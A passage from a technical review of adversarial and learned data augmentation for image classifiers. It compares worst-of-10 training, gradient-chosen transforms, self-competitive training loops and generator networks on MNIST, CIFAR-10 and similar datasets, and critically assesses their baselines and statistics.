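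Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, found the same weakness of gradient search in a system that estimates an aircraft's position from pictures of a runway. They rotated 100 images by up to 30 degrees to imitate a banking aircraft. Even with the angle as the only parameter, a gradient attack taken from AutoAttack did no better than random search. When they also varied the contrast, the gradient attack did worse than random search. GeoRobust found the most failures in both tests.

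Their results agree with those of Engstrom and colleagues, but some of the gradient attack's difficulty may be specific to the runway-detection system. When the network fails to find the runway, the program assigns a fixed error of 5,000 metres, which has zero gradient. The estimate can also jump when the network switches to a different candidate runway. An image classifier's logits, by contrast, change continuously.

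### Training on the worst of ten

Worst-of-10 can also make training samples: each time the network uses an image, the program draws ten transforms and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long. Ordinary random augmentation draws from the same transforms and also trains on one altered copy at a time, so comparing the two methods comes close to separating the effect of hard samples from the effect of varied ones.

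| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random augmentation | 99.53% | 95.79% |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.48% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.02% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 52.76% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation raised accuracy under the grid search by 56 points over standard training. Training on the hardest of ten random transformations (worst-of-10) added another 10 points, so variety produced most of the gain, but hardness made a clear difference. Worst-of-10 training also lowered clean accuracy less, by 1.3 points from the standard network's 92.62%, compared with 2.6 points for random augmentation.

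On ImageNet, nearly all of the gain seems to come from the hardness of the samples, but this comparison is less convincing because something else may have lowered the accuracy of the randomly augmented network. Random augmentation reduced clean accuracy by ten points and the harder samples did not reduce it, although one would expect harder samples to reduce it more. The randomly augmented network was also more accurate on randomly transformed photographs (68.60%) than on unaltered ones.

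Engstrom and colleagues also had the network classify several randomly transformed copies of each test image and used the most common answer. Together with worst-of-10 training on a slightly wider range of transforms, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid search further, to 81.52%.

Ten random transforms cover a range of three parameters much better than a range of six. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) trained MNIST networks on the worst of ten random transforms. With only rotations and shifts, the networks reached 87.16% accuracy under a grid search attack. With shearing and two scale factors added, for six parameters in total, they reached 75.91% when the attack also drew ten transforms and 39.58% when it drew a hundred. A grid search over six parameters is impractical for training, since even five values per parameter make 15,625 combinations.

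Barbany Mayor also tried an evolution strategy, which needs no gradients. It keeps the worst transform found so far for each image and tests random variations of it in later passes through the training set. With three parameters and ten tries per step, it did about as well as worst-of-10. With six parameters, one of three training runs went badly wrong, so worst-of-10 was the safer choice.

### Training on samples chosen by gradients

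A weak attack can still produce useful training samples, but which shifts are useful depends on both the image and the current classifier. *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Image Classification* (Fawzi, Samulowitz and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a classifier that tells vertical lines from horizontal ones. Moving a vertical line up or down hardly changes its score, so training on such copies teaches the classifier almost nothing, whereas moving the line sideways changes the score a great deal.

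The method searches the six affine parameters for the highest loss. At each step, it approximates the loss as a linear function of the parameters and finds the best change within a small "trust region", where it assumes the approximation holds. Each parameter can change by at most 0.05 per step, so the best change moves every parameter by the full 0.05 in whichever direction raises the loss. After five such steps, each parameter is still within 0.25 of its starting value. During training, the method alters each image with probability 0.3.

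On a reduced MNIST training set of 5,000 digits, the test error was 1.84% without augmentation, 1.58% with random affine transforms and 1.03% with the gradient search. On Small-NORB, a dataset of photographed objects in five categories, the corresponding errors were 6.80%, 6.49% and 4.02%. The search therefore improved clean accuracy much more than random augmentation did. But the comparison may overstate the value of the gradient. Random transforms within the same limits are often mild, while the search tends to push parameters toward their limits, so its samples may have been more strongly transformed.

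In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) controlled for the size of the transform. Their algorithm, ManiFool, adapts DeepFool to geometric changes. At each step, it computes the pixel change that would most quickly reduce the predicted class's lead over a wrong class, then applies the small transform that best matches this change. It repeats these steps until the prediction changes. It runs this search for several of the highest-scoring wrong classes and keeps the smallest transform found. A transform's size is the length of the path the image takes through pixel space as the transform gradually takes effect, divided by the norm of the image.

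ManiFool stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, so it is closer in purpose to the mixed-target loss than a search for the highest loss is. On 1,000 MNIST digits, Kanbak and colleagues compared it with Manitest, which searches a grid for the smallest transform that changes the prediction. For rotations and shifts, the average transform size was 1.40 with ManiFool and 1.33 with Manitest, and ManiFool took 3.6 seconds per image instead of 23.9. When scaling was also allowed, the averages were 1.26 and 1.25. Gradient search therefore found nearly the smallest transforms on MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that this holds generally, given the loss surfaces they found, and Kanbak and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on photographs.

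Kanbak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, using ManiFool's affine samples. After one extra pass, the average size of the transform needed to fool the network rose from 1.13 to 1.78. An extra pass on random transforms of ManiFool's median size raised it to 1.55, and one on the original images left it at 1.10. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from transforming the images at all, and one third from choosing the transforms with ManiFool. They also used ManiFool to measure these sizes, which may favour the network trained on its samples. Test accuracy fell by 0.6%.

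### Penalising changed predictions

Yang and colleagues obtained larger gains by changing the training loss. They add a penalty when the network gives different probabilities to an image $x$ and its transformed copy $x'$. One version of the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x') + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x'),\, p(x)\big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the transformed copy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With worst-of-10 samples, the penalty raised accuracy under the grid search from 71.17% to 77.47% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, accuracy rose from 90.35% to 92.71%.

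The next table compares three ways of choosing the transform on CIFAR-10. The figures with a penalty come from a version that computes cross-entropy on the unaltered image and uses the transformed copy only in the penalty.

| How training chose the transform | Grid accuracy without penalty | Grid accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 58.29% | 73.50% |
| Worst-of-10 | 71.17% | 77.34% |
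| Five gradient steps | 69.74% | 78.89% |

Random transforms with the penalty did better than worst-of-10 without it and took much less computation, so a better loss can make up for easier samples. Harder samples still added four to five points on top of the penalty. Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy under the grid search on the test set, which slightly favours the penalised networks, although they report that a wide range of values worked. Doubling the number of random draws to 20 raised the penalised result only to 77.52%, and training took about three times as long.

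The gradient samples trained networks well even though the gradient search was a poor attack. Without the penalty, the network trained on them kept 89.87% accuracy under the gradient attack but only 69.74% under the grid search. Training may not need the worst transform for every image. Each pass starts the search from a new random point, so over many passes the network trains on a varied set of fairly hard transforms.

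The penalty lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.76% to 90.41%, but raised it on SVHN from 95.48% with standard training to 96.13%. Yang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the most robust classifier is also the most accurate on clean images, provided that small rotations and shifts never change the label and the network is flexible enough. SVHN nearly meets the label condition, since digits stay recognisable when rotated by up to 30 degrees.

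### Pixel robustness does not carry over

Adversarial training on pixel changes gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks had 6.02% accuracy under the grid search, compared with 2.80% for the standard network. On MNIST, such training lowered this accuracy from 26.02% to 1.20%. When the researchers combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the separate losses.

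*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that robustness to small brightness changes can conflict with robustness to shifts. The proof uses a simplified two-class problem in which one pixel is strongly informative and many others are weakly informative. A classifier that relies on the strong pixel resists small changes in brightness but fails when a shift moves that pixel. If it relies on the weak pixels instead, it withstands the shift, but small changes to all of them at once can fool it. Photographs are more complicated, so the proof shows a possible cause of the conflict but not that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

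*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that existing defences against pixel changes fail when an attack also rotates and shifts the image. The best defence trained for the study was a version of TRADES adapted to the combined attack. Training on one kind of hard sample therefore seems to protect mainly against that kind of change.

### Consequences for gradient-driven manipulators

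The affine manipulator of Saberi and Faghih follows the gradient over six parameters, one image at a time, so it probably runs into the same local maxima and flat regions. It may settle on a slight rotation that barely makes the image harder to classify and miss a harder one a few degrees away. The results of Fawzi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues suggest that its samples can still be useful. But if the manipulator fails to make an image hard, that doesn't show that the network can handle all small rotations of it.

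The goals also differ. Engstrom and colleagues looked for the highest loss, while the mixed-target loss with equal weights is lowest at the boundary. Reaching the boundary is easier than finding the highest loss beyond it, and ManiFool reached it efficiently on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10, gradient search failed to cross the boundary for some images after 200 steps, although some allowed transform would have crossed it for nearly all of them. A search for the boundary could stall in the same places.

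Worst-of-10 has the opposite problem, because it selects the transform with the highest loss, which may be far past the boundary. A program could avoid both problems by combining random draws with bisection. If one of ten random transforms fools the network, the program can bisect between that transform and no transform, scaling the angle and shift together. If none fools the network, the one with the lowest margin is a better starting point for gradient descent than the unaltered image.

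The results for rotations and shifts do not apply to warps with many parameters, such as flow fields. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* treats sensitivity to rotations and shifts as a global weakness and sensitivity to flow fields as a local one. Xiao and colleagues' gradient search over flow fields rarely failed on CIFAR-10, while ten random draws would cover almost none of the 2,048-parameter space.

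The smooth warp of Saberi and Faghih lies somewhere in between, since its smoothing leaves only a few regions that move independently. Nugent and Deng (*Procedural Adversarial Learning*, 2026) show that a search without gradients can still work with dozens of parameters. They trained networks on computer-generated scenes with 13 to 69 parameters for properties such as lighting, layout and shape. During training, several evolution strategies searched for scenes with high error, and the network trained on every scene they tried. Compared with training on uniformly random scenes, this reduced the worst error that a strong search could find by an average factor of 2.11. The tasks were finding chairs in an image, estimating the slope of surfaces and estimating human poses, so they did not test whether the method would help a classifier.

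## The self-competitive training loop and its results

Saberi and Faghih designed their three manipulators for a training loop they call a Self-Competitive Neural Network (SCNN). The loop alternates between training a classifier and using it to make harder images. Their paper appeared in 2020 in the proceedings of the International Symposium on Visual Computing, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

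Each cycle has three steps:

1. Train the classifier on the original images.
2. Freeze its weights, pick a manipulator at random, and use gradient descent on the mixed-target loss to make hard versions of the original images.
3. Unfreeze the weights and train the classifier on the hard versions under their original labels.

The cycle repeats as long as the classifier's accuracy keeps rising. Suppose the search in the first cycle finds a slant at which the classifier mistakes a 2 for an 8. Step 3 moves the boundary so that the classifier recognizes the slanted 2 as a 2 again, and the search in the second cycle has to find a steeper slant or some other change.

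Every search starts from an original image, but the distortions can still grow from cycle to cycle. A better classifier may have wider margins, in which case the search needs a larger change to reach the boundary. Later cycles are therefore probably more likely to change an image so much that it belongs to a different class.

### Online and offline training

In the online version, a single network goes through all the cycles. In the offline version, the loop only collects samples, and a new network then trains from scratch on those samples and the original images. The offline version takes more computation, but Saberi and Faghih found it more accurate. It reached 98.25% with a small MNIST training set, compared with 97.63% for the online version, and 91.45% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 91.03%.

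The offline result casts some doubt on the idea that the samples improve accuracy because they are close to the boundary. The search moved them toward the boundaries of earlier networks, but the new network has its own boundary. Some of the hardness probably carries over, as it did for most of the skull scans that Friedrich and colleagues warped using a single classifier, but many of the samples may be ordinary varied images to the new network.

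Random augmentation also did better offline than online, by 0.44 points on MNIST and 0.20 on Fashion-MNIST. For the hard samples, the gains were 0.62 and 0.42 points. A good part of the offline advantage therefore doesn't come from the hardness of the samples. One possible reason for it is that step 3 of the online version trains only on altered images, so the network can get worse at classifying ordinary ones, while the offline version trains on both together.

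### Comparison with a generative adversarial network

The loop resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way to produce new data. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. They train against each other on

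$$\underset{\text{real images}}{\text{average}}\;\log D \;\;+\;\; \underset{\text{generated images}}{\text{average}}\;\log(1-D)$$

The discriminator's training raises this value by separating real images from generated ones, and the generator's training lowers it by making them harder to separate. With unlimited capacity and data, the game ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ outputs 1/2 for every image.

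An SCNN's classifier separates the ordinary classes, such as 2 and 8. The SCNN has no discriminator to separate real images from generated ones, and no generator that learns from one image to the next. A manipulator's parameters belong to a single image, so every new sample needs its own gradient search, whereas a trained generator produces an image in one forward pass.

Saberi and Faghih stress that the classifier and manipulator minimise separate losses instead of playing a minimax game like a GAN's, where one network's gain is always the other's loss. If the classifier trains on ordinary cross-entropy, its loss on an altered image is $-\log p_y$, and the manipulator's is $-\log p_y - \alpha \log p_w$. They conflict only over the second term, which rewards the manipulator for making the nearest wrong class more probable. With $\alpha = 1$, the manipulator's loss is lowest when the correct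 class and the nearest wrong class are equally probable. As in a minimax game, the SCNN loop isn't guaranteed to settle, because each round of training moves the boundary that the previous samples aimed for.

They also argue that GANs may fail to converge and need a lot of data to train the discriminator, which makes them impractical for small datasets. An SCNN can start from 1,000 labelled images, and each sample it generates comes with a label. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a GAN's generator can collapse and turn many different noise inputs into the same image. This is less likely with an SCNN because its samples start from different photographs or digits. However, an SCNN has no discriminator to check whether its samples look real.

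Saberi and Faghih describe *Jointly Optimize Data Augmentation and Network Training* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2018) as the closest earlier work. Peng's team trained a second network to choose rotations, scalings and occlusions that were harder than random ones for a network that locates people's joints. When the second network produced rotations directly, it easily settled on turning people upside down, which was the hardest change in most cases. An SCNN replaces the second network with a search for each image. Aiming for a tie instead of the highest loss reduces the tendency toward such extremes but does not rule them out.

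### Three experiments

For the two greyscale datasets, Saberi and Faghih used a small convolutional network (CNN). It had three blocks with 64, 128 and 256 filters, followed by a layer of 512 units. For CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-18 with dropout.

| Dataset | Original images | Hard samples | Cycles | Hard samples per original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST subset | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
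| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 600,000 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 5 | 2 |

The next table gives clean accuracy on the test images. For the MNIST subset, the random augmentation used Augmentor, a library that applies rotations, flips, elastic warps and other changes with random settings. Cubuk and colleagues' AutoAugment uses reinforcement learning to find the combination of standard alterations that gives the best validation accuracy.

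| Dataset and version | No augmentation | Random augmentation | AutoAugment | SCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST subset, online | 94.26% | 96.20% | not tested | 97.63% |
| MNIST subset, offline | 94.26% | 96.64% | not tested | 98.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST, online | 90.11% | 90.54% | not tested | 91.03% |
| Fashion-MNIST, offline | 90.11% | 90.74% | not tested | 91.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 93.3% | 93.83% | 94.11% |

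The SCNN's headline gains over no augmentation are 3.99 points on MNIST, 1.34 on Fashion-MNIST and 4.91 on CIFAR-10, using the offline figures where there are two. (The paper's introduction gives the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 gains as 1.35 and 4.85.) Over the best other augmentation in the table, the gains are 1.61, 0.71 and 0.28 points, respectively. On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment alone achieved 94% of the SCNN's improvement over no augmentation.

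The strongest result is on MNIST, where hard samples cut the error from 3.36% with random augmentation to 1.75%. That experiment also used by far the most samples per original image. Across the experiments, the gain over other augmentation falls along with the number of samples per image, so the results can't show whether the method works best on small datasets, on digits, or simply when it generates a thousand samples per image.

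It is unclear whether the offline or online loop produced the CIFAR-10 figure. The August 2020 version of the paper labels the accuracy curve "Offline" and gives the final accuracy after 100 passes through the data. In the October version, Saberi and Faghih label it "Online" and describe retraining the network on original and generated images after pass 150, which at first lowered its accuracy. Both versions report the same accuracies. If the other networks didn't get the same extra training, it could account for some of the 0.28 points.

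### How good the random baselines were

Flips are a poor choice for digits. A mirrored 3 is not a digit, and an angular 2 can turn into something like a 5. Augmentor lets the user choose which operations to apply and how often, so leaving flips out would have been easy. The paper gives neither the settings nor the number of random images, so it is unclear how much the flips harmed the baseline.

The library's own paper contains almost the same experiment without flips. Bloice, Stocker and Holzinger (2017), in *Augmentor*, trained a CNN on 1,000 MNIST digits and reached 93.94% accuracy. They then added 10,000 altered digits, warping every one and rotating about half of them by up to 10 degrees, and reached 97.28%. This is 0.64 points above the random baseline of Saberi and Faghih, from a slightly weaker starting point. The SCNN beat this result by only 0.97 points offline and 0.35 online,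 using a hundred times as many altered images. The two experiments used different networks and different digits, so the exact differences mean little, but the results suggest that better-chosen random changes would have closed a good part of the gap between the random baseline and the SCNN.

The CIFAR-10 baselines look weak too. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, trained a ResNet-18 five times for each augmentation setting. The average accuracy was 89.37% without augmentation, almost the same as Saberi and Faghih's 89.2%. Left-right flips and small random shifts alone raised it to 95.28%, more than a percentage point above the SCNN. Also blanking out a random square, which they call cutout, raised it to 96.01%.

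Training length may explain part of this. DeVries and Taylor trained for 200 passes, and strong augmentation often needs long training to improve accuracy. A short schedule would limit the SCNN as well as the methods it was compared with, so the comparison within the paper could still be fair. But Saberi and Faghih did not run the more useful test of whether hard samples improve a well-trained network that already uses flips and shifts, which are standard practice on CIFAR-10.

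The SCNN made only two hard samples per CIFAR-10 image, yet accuracy rose by almost five points. Standard augmentation, by comparison, usually changes each image differently in every pass, so over 100 passes a network trains on about five million different images. The method would be very efficient if the hard samples were the only addition, but it's unclear from the paper whether the SCNN's network also trained with ordinary flips and shifts, which could account for most of the gain.

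### One run each, and an unclear stopping rule

Saberi and Faghih report a single figure for each method, with no repeated runs or measure of spread. Training uses random starting weights and a random order of images, so accuracy varies from run to run. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. The average accuracy was 94.42%, the standard deviation was 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Picard trained another small ResNet with 500 random seeds for *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), and Jordan cites a gap of 1.3 points between seeds from that work.

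Jordan's figure of 0.15 points for the standard deviation of a single run implies a standard deviation of $0.15 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.21 points, for the difference between two runs. If the SCNN and AutoAugment were equally good, the SCNN would still lead by 0.28 points or more about 9% of the time, so its CIFAR-10 lead over AutoAugment is weak evidence. Variation of this size can't explain the leads of 1.61 points on MNIST and 0.71 on Fashion-MNIST, but networks trained on only 1,000 images may vary more, and a different thousand digits would give a different result.

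The stopping rule may also have biased the result upward. The loop should continue while accuracy improves, but the paper mentions no validation set (labelled images kept apart for such decisions), so test accuracy may have decided when to stop. Picking the best of five equally good networks on the test set would add about 0.17 points on average, if their accuracies varied independently with Jordan's standard deviation of 0.15 points. Jordan also showed that such lucky gains nearly vanish on new images. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

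Saberi and Faghih may have fixed the number of cycles in advance, because 50, 10 and 5 are suspiciously round for a process that ends when accuracy stops rising. Fixing them would avoid the bias if they chose the numbers without looking at test results. DeVries and Taylor made a similar choice, the size of the erased square, by setting aside 10% of the training images. With 1,000 digits, this would leave only 100 for validation, so a single digit would change the accuracy by one percentage point. A fixed number of cycles is probably better for small datasets.

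### Missing controls

The SCNN's samples are harder than Augmentor's and also come from different transformations, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. A control would use the same three manipulators with random parameters of similar strength, the same number of samples, and the same amount of training. Saberi and Faghih report no such control. Gradient search over rotations and shifts often stalls before reaching the decision boundary, and they don't report how many samples changed the predicted class or how close the logit margins came to zero. There is therefore no direct evidence that most samples reached the boundary.

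Training on the hardest alterations can work less well than choosing alterations at random. In *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021) trained a large network on CIFAR-10 and, after each pass, measured which standard alteration gave the highest average loss over the training set. On average over five runs, using that alteration in the next pass lowered accuracy by 1.1 points from a baseline of 96.8%, while choosing alterations at random raised it by 0.5 points. The hardest choices also varied little, with rotation, colour inversion and brightness making up more than half of them, mostly at the highest strengths.

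This does not test the SCNN, because the SCNN chooses parameters for each image separately and aims for a tie. Engstrom and colleagues chose the hardest rotation and shift for each image, and this worked better than random variety. The missing control could therefore have favored either hard or random samples.

The paper also lacks an ablation that removes one manipulator at a time to measure its contribution. The contribution of learned erasing is the most doubtful of the three. DeVries and Taylor first designed cutout to cover the parts of an image that most strongly activated the network, then found that covering random squares worked equally well. In *KeepAugment*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2020) did the opposite of Saberi and Faghih by protecting the most influential regions from erasure. This raised a ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.6% to 96.1% with squares 16 pixels wide, but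 lowered it slightly, from 95.3% to 95.1%, with squares 8 pixels wide.

An 8-pixel square covers one cell of the SCNN's 4-by-4 mask on a CIFAR-10 image. Erasing one influential cell may therefore do no harm, but erasing several could remove the object the label refers to. If erasing hurt performance, the affine transforms and warps may have improved it by more than the overall gain, and a version without erasing would do better.

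### The claim about robustness

Saberi and Faghih conclude that both accuracy and robustness improved over the baseline networks, but they report no tests of robustness, such as accuracy under pixel attacks, common corruptions, rotations, or shifts. All published accuracies are for clean test images. Their training curves show less overfitting, meaning a smaller gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones, but those new images are also unaltered.

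Training on rotated, shifted and warped images probably makes the network somewhat more robust to spatial changes. But Engstrom and colleagues got a large gain of this kind from random augmentation alone, so an SCNN would have to outperform a randomly augmented network to show that the hardness of its samples helps. There is less reason to expect robustness to small adversarial pixel changes, since none of the three manipulators produces the faint patterns that these attacks use.

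## Networks trained to produce hard transformations

Searching separately for every hard sample, as a self-competitive network does, is expensive. If each search takes 20 steps, a million samples take 20 million forward and backward passes through the classifier. An alternative is to train a second network, the generator, that takes an image and outputs the parameters of its alteration in one forward pass:

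$$\phi = g(x, z; \psi)$$

Here $z$ is a vector of random numbers, which lets one image yield many different alterations, and $\psi$ stands for the generator's weights, which all images share. The gradient for the weights needs only one more factor in the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\psi L = \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial \psi}\right)^{\top} \nabla_\phi L$$

The generator is fast, but it needs enough images to learn from. It only approximates the best parameters for a given image, so its samples will tend to land less exactly on the boundary. It can also learn to apply the same alteration to every image, as the network of Peng and colleagues did when it turned images of people upside down.

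### A generator and two discriminators

Mounsaveng, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Learning of General Transformations for Data Augmentation*, built such a generator from two parts. A spatial transformer first applies an affine transform that depends on the image and the noise. An encoder-decoder then compresses and rebuilds the result, and can change any pixel as it does so. The spatial transformer learned changes to the whole image, and the encoder-decoder learned local distortions and colour changes.

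Because the encoder-decoder could turn a cat into a dog or into noise, Mounsaveng and colleagues train two further networks to restrain the generator. The class discriminator $D^C$ receives an image and a label and estimates the probability that the image is a real member of that class. The dissimilarity discriminator $D^D$ receives two images. It learns to give a high score to two different real images of the same class and a low score to an image paired with its own altered copy. With $x' = G(x,z)$ as the altered image, the generator minimises the average of

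$$L_G = -\lambda_C \log D^C(x', y) \;-\; \lambda_D \log D^D(x, x') \;-\; \lambda_H \log\big(1 - p_y(x')\big)$$

where $p_y$ is the classifier's probability for the true class, and the three weights $\lambda$ come from tuning on a validation set.

The class term, with weight $\lambda_C$, penalises images that look unreal or no longer fit their label. $D^C$ is never trained on a real 9 labelled as a 4, so it can learn about wrong labels only from the generator's mistakes. The dissimilarity term, with weight $\lambda_D$, prevents the generator from returning the original image unchanged, which the class discriminator would fully accept. The hardness term, with weight $\lambda_H$, prevents the generator from producing only images that the classifier already classifies confidently.

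With two classes and logit margin $m$, the hardness term equals $\log(1+e^m)$, whose slope is $p_y$. The push away from the true class therefore weakens as the margin falls, from 0.95 at a margin of 3 to 0.5 at the boundary and 0.05 at a margin of −3. Maximising the cross-entropy instead gives a gradient that grows past the boundary. However, unlike the mixed-target loss, the hardness term has no minimum at the boundary, so where a sample ends up depends on the balance with the two discriminators. Mounsaveng and colleagues write that their samples lie close to the decision boundaries, but they report no margins.

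The classifier trains on real and altered images together, and training alternates between the four networks, one small batch at a time.

### Results with few training images

The table gives clean accuracy with small training sets. Light augmentation shifts the image by up to 4 pixels. Strong augmentation also rotates it by up to 10 degrees, scales it by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and, on CIFAR-10 only, flips it left to right.

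| Dataset and training images | No augmentation | Light | Strong | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 550 | 90.81% | 97.55% | 98.50% | 98.61% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 | 79.02% | 78.96% | 80.37% | 82.43% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 79.55% | 84.48% | 84.33% | 86.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 66.73% | 74.76% | 77.74% | 80.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the learned transformations gained almost 14 points over no augmentation and 2.8 over strong hand-made augmentation. The advantage over hand-made augmentation shrank to about half a point with all 50,000 images, and with only 1,000 images hand-made augmentation did better. Mounsaveng and colleagues explain that a generator trained on so few images produces poor samples. The survey *Data augmentation with automated machine learning* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) also lists overfitting on small datasets as a known weakness of generative models. Saberi and Faghih gave the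 same reason for searching image by image, and the 1,000-image result supports them on this point.

On MNIST, random shifts, rotations and changes of size reached 98.50% accuracy with 550 digits, slightly more than the self-competitive network's 98.25% with 1,000. The classifiers differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the one trained on 550 digits was less accurate without augmentation, so it did not obviously have an easier task. This adds to the evidence that Saberi and Faghih's random baseline was weak, and suggests that a well-chosen one would remove much or all of their lead on MNIST.

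The MNIST result for learned augmentation is uncertain. In a second table comparing their method with other automatic ones, Mounsaveng and colleagues report 96.0% for what appears to be the same experiment. If 96.0% is correct, strong hand-made augmentation beat the generator by 2.5 points.

### Removing the hardness term

The most informative experiment in the paper takes the CIFAR-10 model apart, again with 4,000 training images.

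| What generates the extra images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.73% |
| Decoder that starts from noise, class discriminator | 68.03% |
| Encoder-decoder, class discriminator | 67.24% |
| Encoder-decoder, dissimilarity discriminator | 67.11% |
| Encoder-decoder, both discriminators | 73.82% |
| Spatial transformer, both discriminators | 70.62% |
| Spatial transformer and encoder-decoder, both discriminators | 80.14% |
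| The same, with the hardness term | 80.51% |

Without the hardness term, the generator gets no signal from the classifier and learns only to make images that are plausible members of their class and differ from the original. With this generator, the classifier reached 80.14% test accuracy, which is 97% of the full method's gain over no augmentation and 2.4 points better than strong hand-made augmentation. Rewarding hardness added 0.37 points, or 37 test images. The paper doesn't report how much accuracy varies between runs. Jordan's repeated runs on the full CIFAR-10 training set imply a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for the difference between two runs, and accuracy probably varies more when training on 4,000 images, so the 0.37-point gain could be due to chance.

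This shows that explicitly targeting the classifier's weaknesses contributed very little here, but hardness may still have helped. A generator that must make its output look like a different photograph may produce fairly hard images even without the term, and nobody measured how hard the images were with or without it.

Some altered MNIST digits look almost like another digit, as one would expect near a class boundary. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the generator turned clothes into simpler, more uniform templates, and on SVHN it zoomed in on the central digit, which is the one to be classified. Both changes seem more likely to make an image easier to classify, and accuracy rose on both datasets.

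The two discriminators together add about seven points of accuracy, but either one alone adds almost nothing. The generator can return the original image if only the class discriminator is used, and nothing checks the label if only the dissimilarity discriminator is used. Mounsaveng and colleagues also conclude that transforming an image is easier than generating one from noise, but their ablation supports this only weakly. They compare 73.82% for transforming with 68.03% for generating from noise, but the transforming model also had a second discriminator. When both models used only the class discriminator, generating from noise did slightly better.

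### Training the generator separately

Mounsaveng and colleagues also trained a generator and then used its output to train a classifier, again on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. The classifier's accuracy exceeded 70% with samples from early in the generator's training, after 200 passes. Accuracy fell with samples from later stages, eventually below that of a classifier trained without augmentation. When they trained the generator and classifier together, accuracy kept rising.

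They argue that a classifier needs the right samples at the right time, and that the late samples were too complex to learn from. The separately trained generator also could not use the hardness term, because it was trained without a classifier. Given the ablation, this difference can account for only a small part of the gap.

This need not contradict Saberi and Faghih, whose offline version beat the online one. Their offline network trained on easy and hard samples collected over all the cycles, and each sample came from a search that started at a real image. A late generator produces only one kind of sample, and its errors affect every image it makes.

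### Learning which standard alterations to use

A safer design restricts the second network to choosing among standard alterations. Peng and colleagues did this for their pose network, which locates people's joints. Their augmentation network divides the range of scalings into 7 bins and the range of rotations into 9, and outputs a probability for each bin. The program draws a bin and then a value from a narrow bell curve inside it. Because the network outputs probabilities instead of a single angle, the program still samples milder rotations when an extreme one has the highest loss.

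Drawing a bin breaks the chain of gradients, so Peng and colleagues replace it with rewards and penalties. For each image, they compare the pose network's loss on the chosen alteration with its loss on a random one. If the chosen alteration is harder, they increase the probability $P_i$ of its bin by a fraction $\rho$ and take the increase equally from the other $k-1$ bins:

$$P_i \leftarrow (1+\rho)\,P_i, \qquad P_j \leftarrow P_j - \frac{\rho P_i}{k-1}$$

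With nine bins and $\rho = 0.1$, a chosen bin with probability 0.2 rises to 0.22, and each of the other eight loses 0.0025. If the alteration is easier than the random one, the chosen bin loses probability in the same way. A similar scheme picks one or two cells of a 4-by-4 grid to blank out in the pose network's internal features rather than in the picture.

On the MPII dataset's validation images, a single pose network located 87.0% of joints when trained with random scaling and rotation, 87.5% when the augmentation network chose the scaling and rotation, and 87.8% when it also chose occlusions. With a larger pose network, the full method raised the test score from 90.9% to 91.5% on MPII and from 93.0% to 94.5% on a smaller sports dataset. The 0.5-point gain from chosen scaling and rotation is fair evidence that harder transformations help, because the baseline used the same two types of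 transformation at random. The further gain from occlusions lacks this control, since the baseline does not appear to have included random occlusions.

Peng and colleagues also plotted the loss against the rotation angle. When rotations were drawn at random from a bell curve centered on zero, the loss stayed high at large angles throughout training. When the augmentation network chose the rotations, the curve flattened out. The network had found a real weakness, but drawing all angles equally often might have fixed much of it, because a bell curve rarely produces large angles.

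### Adversarial AutoAugment

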